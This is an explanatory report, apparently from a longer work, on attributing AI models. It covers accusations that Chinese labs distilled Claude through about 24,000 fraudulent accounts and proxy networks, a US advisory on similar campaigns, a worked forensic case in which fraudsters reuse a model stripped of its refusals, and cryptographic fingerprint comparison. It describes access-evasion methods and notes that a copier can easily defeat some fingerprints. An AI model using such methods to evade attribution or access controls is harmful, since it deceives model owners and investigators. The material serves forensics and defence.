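The largest public accusations so far concern distillation, and investigators have relied mainly on evidence from customer accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The company said this broke its terms of service and its ban on access from certain regions.

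The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which was mostly interested in reasoning and in grading answers. Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which also sought skills such as coding and operating a computer. It attributed over 13 million, most of the total, to MiniMax.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary customer could easily reach, so the investigators had to link accounts. According to TechInformed, they used IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic said it had used metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek and, according to VentureBeat, expressed "high confidence"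 in all three attributions.

None of these four kinds of evidence comes from inside a model. Comparing hidden units could help check whether someone had stolen Claude's weights. Theft would be more serious than distillation, which the comparison wouldn't reveal. Anthropic could make the comparison privately for any model the accused companies have published.

Account evidence can show who collected Claude's answers, but not whether they then trained a particular model on them. Text-based tests may show that a model learned from text like Claude's, though not who collected it, so an investigator with both kinds of evidence would have a much stronger case. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so outsiders could test that model if Anthropic released a suitable set of Claude's answers.

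In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. A 90 per cent cut to 16 million exchanges would still leave 1.6 million, more than ten times what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. The estimate presumably also excludes any campaign that Anthropic has failed to detect.

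### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

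Much of the advisory describes how the companies allegedly got access, and this evidence again consists of patterns in accounts and traffic. The companies allegedly sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that hide a customer's details, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

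The advisory goes further than Anthropic did in February by linking collected answers to the particular models trained on them. For example, the agencies state that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi-K3 and GPT-4o data to train Kimi-K2. Establishing this would take evidence beyond traffic logs, such as internal documents, an informant or tests on the finished models. The entries for Moonshot and DeepSeek list dates, skills and the US models involved, but don't report any comparison of weights, activations or outputs. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, in which case outsiders have to decide how far to trust them.

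Some details in the DeepSeek entry are hard to reconcile. It covers late 2024 to mid-2025 and lists Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the US models whose answers DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released both R1 and V3 by January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 that February and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither Claude model can have contributed to the original R1 or V3. They could have contributed to later updates, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period the entry covers. The agencies may have combined several campaigns in one list.

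The list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, which Rawat and colleagues' preliminary tests had suggested as a possible teacher of R1. So far, the public technical evidence and the government's account don't corroborate each other on a specific teacher. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under Apache 2.0, so Moonshot could have used that model without a fraudulent account or a proxy.

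The agencies also call distillation "the critical core" of the companies' AI development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the public figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. It adds that Anthropic has now attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs.

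If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. A small share can still matter, because developers use far less text for fine-tuning than for pretraining, and a few billion tokens of good reasoning could make a large difference at that stage. Only the companies' training records would show how they used the text.

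The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no reply from either company. A company accused of distillation would not answer the accusation by denying that it had copied weights. It could more usefully disclose where its training text came from, much as Upstage opened its training records when it faced a different accusation.

### A seized server

Investigators have far better access to a model when they seize the machine that runs it. Suppose police seize a server that a fraud ring used to write messages to its victims. They find a language model on the disk, but someone has renamed the files, deleted the documentation and altered the weights. The numbers in this example are invented unless they come from earlier studies.

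The examiner first copies the disk and hashes every file, so others can check that nobody changed the evidence. If the server is still running, the examiner also records which files the program has loaded, because a disk may hold several models and the fraudsters may have used only one.

The examiner next looks for exact copies. None of the files has the same hash as a published one, but each file contains many weight tables, which the examiner can hash separately. If someone had fine-tuned only the last few layers, the tables in the earlier layers would still be identical to the original's, and the examiner could identify the original immediately. Here, every table has changed, so the examiner has to use a similarity test.

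There is no need to compare the model with everything on Hugging Face:

| Step | Models left to consider |
|---|---|
| All text-generation models on the site | 441,895 |
| Same number of layers, width and vocabulary | 6,000 |
| Separately trained base models among those | 12 |
| Base models whose hidden units match | 1 |
| Public descendants of the matching base model | 900 |
| Descendants whose changes also appear in the server's model | 1 |

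Testing the 12 base models before their descendants greatly reduces the risk of a false match. At a p-value cut-off of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a false match among 12 independent models is about 0.1 per cent. Testing all 6,000 models would produce 0.6 false matches on average.

Suppose base model B matches with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰ and the other 11 give p-values between 0.08 and 0.93. If none had matched, the examiner could try the robust test in case someone had reordered the hidden units, then look at models with other shapes in case someone had removed or added layers.

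All 900 of B's descendants match B, so finding the one closest to the server model requires a different comparison. The examiner subtracts B's weights from the server model's and from each descendant's, then computes the cosine similarity between the server model's difference and each descendant's. Li and colleagues found with their witness method that separate fine-tuning runs usually give a cosine close to zero, so a much higher value suggests shared fine-tuning.

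Descendant D is a public version of B whose developer trained it not to refuse harmful requests. In a simplified case with two weights, D differs from B by (3, 0) and the server's model differs from B by (3, 1.2). The cosine between these changes is 3×3 / (3 × √(3² + 1.2²)), or about 0.93. The server's model seems to contain all of D's changes plus a further change of (0, 1.2).

The weights don't establish that D came first. However, D had been on a public site for five months before anyone rented the server, so the fraudsters most likely downloaded D and trained it further.

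Activations play a smaller part here because the examiner has the weights. They would matter more if the fraudsters' software kept the weights in an encrypted or unfamiliar format. The examiner could then run the software on chosen texts, record its activations from memory and compare them with B's.

### From the model to the person

The match gives police a probable history of the model, from B to D to the version on the server. They can ask D's developer what D was trained to do, and warn other investigators to look for the same version.

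The final change could be more valuable than the match with B. If police seize a second server months later and its model also differs from D by something close to (0, 1.2), the two models almost certainly share a source besides D. The same group might have run both servers, or one person might have sold the altered model to several groups. Either way, investigators would have a reason to compare payments and contacts across the two cases.

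None of this identifies the person who altered the model. Suppose 20,000 people downloaded D and police find it on one person's laptop. If the culprit is among those 20,000 and nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that the laptop's owner is the culprit is 1 in 20,000. Finding the server's exact altered file on the laptop would be much stronger evidence, because few people would have it. But the owner could have bought the file from whoever made it, and might never have used the server.

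The base model's origin is even weaker evidence of who was responsible. Developers all over the world build on Alibaba's Qwen, so if B were a Qwen model, that would hardly make a Chinese culprit more likely. Alibaba would have no more connection to the fraud than to any other use of its published weights. Police would have to identify the people responsible from login records, payments, messages and any training data left on the disk.

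The messages may also not have come from the model on the server. If police have the messages and the prompts that produced them, the examiner can measure how probable each message is under the server's model, under D and B, and under several unrelated models. A clearly higher probability under the server's model would support the link. But the test may not distinguish between the models if the fraudsters edited the messages heavily or if the messages are short and formulaic.

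### Comparing a secret model without handing it over

If no public model had matched, the server might have been running a leaked copy of a secret one. To check this, police would need help from labs that might own the model. A lab would be reluctant to send its weights to an outside examiner, because each extra copy could be stolen. The police may not want to send their evidence to the lab either, especially if a leak would embarrass the lab.

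The simplest solution is a neutral examiner. Both sides bring their weights to an isolated computer, where the examiner runs an agreed test and releases only the result. The lab can require the examiner to erase the lab's weights afterwards. This arrangement allows the strongest tests, including matching hidden units, but both sides have to trust the examiner and the computer.

Alternatively, the police could let the lab run the test on its own machines. They could mix the seized model with nine unrelated ones and not say which is which. If the lab reported a match with one of the unrelated models, the police would know something was wrong with the test. This wouldn't catch a lab that finds a real match and denies it, though.

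A third option is for the lab to share a fingerprint instead of its weights. For CKA on 200 texts, this would be a table of 40,000 numbers, which is tiny compared with a large model and reveals little about individual weights. Matching hidden units requires the activations themselves, and these can reveal much more. The earlier example MLP had a unit with two incoming weights, w₁ and w₂. Suppose the lab discloses that inputs of 3 and 1 give the unit a value of 5, and that inputs of 1 and 1 give it a value of 3. Then

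3w₁ + w₂ = 5 and w₁ + w₂ = 3,

so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. Anyone who sees both the inputs to a layer and the values of its units, before the nonlinear function, can recover the weights in the same way. For a unit with 4,096 incoming weights, 4,096 sufficiently varied tokens would be enough. A lab that shares activations should therefore keep the layer's inputs secret and use as few tokens as the test allows.

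The two sides can also compare fingerprints without showing them to each other. Many similarity scores are cosines, and once both fingerprints are scaled to length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. For example, if the lab's fingerprint is (3, 1) and the police's is (2, 5), the sum is 3×2 + 1×5 = 11. This example skips the scaling to keep the numbers whole. Standard cryptographic methods can calculate the sum privately. Hashing the fingerprints wouldn't work, because an altered copy's fingerprint is similar but not identical to the original's.

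1. A neutral helper gives the lab a random list, (4, 7), and the number 10. It gives the police another random list, (1, 2), and the number 8. The helper chose 10 and 8 because they add up to 4×1 + 7×2 = 18.
2. The lab adds its random list to its fingerprint and sends the police (7, 8). The police do the same with theirs and send the lab (3, 7).
3. The police multiply the list they received by their own fingerprint and add their number, which gives 7×2 + 8×5 + 8 = 62. They send this to the lab.
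4. The lab multiplies its random list by the list it received, which gives 4×3 + 7×7 = 61. It subtracts this from 62 and adds its own number, which gives 62 − 61 + 10 = 11.

The lab has the correct answer, but it and the police have seen only disguised versions of each other's fingerprints. The helper has seen neither. A real system would draw the random numbers from a very large range, so that the disguised lists revealed nothing. The police could then repeat the calculation with fresh random numbers and the roles reversed, so they don't have to rely on the lab to report the result.

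This procedure can handle CKA, which is the cosine between two tables, as well as the refusal direction and TrFP's layer-by-layer measurements. TrFP looks the most promising of the three, because CKA produces false matches and a copier can easily defeat the refusal direction. Matching hidden units gives stronger evidence, but it requires searching for the best pairing among thousands of units, which is much harder to do privately than adding up products.

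Privacy also makes cheating harder to spot. A lab that wanted to hide a leak could enter random numbers instead of its real fingerprint, and the score would be low. Police could extract the lab's secret by entering (1, 0) as their fingerprint, which would return 3, the lab's first number, and then (0, 1), which would return the second. The two sides should therefore limit the number of comparisons and publish hashes of their fingerprints beforehand. If a dispute arises, a court-appointed examiner can check that each fingerprint came from the right model.
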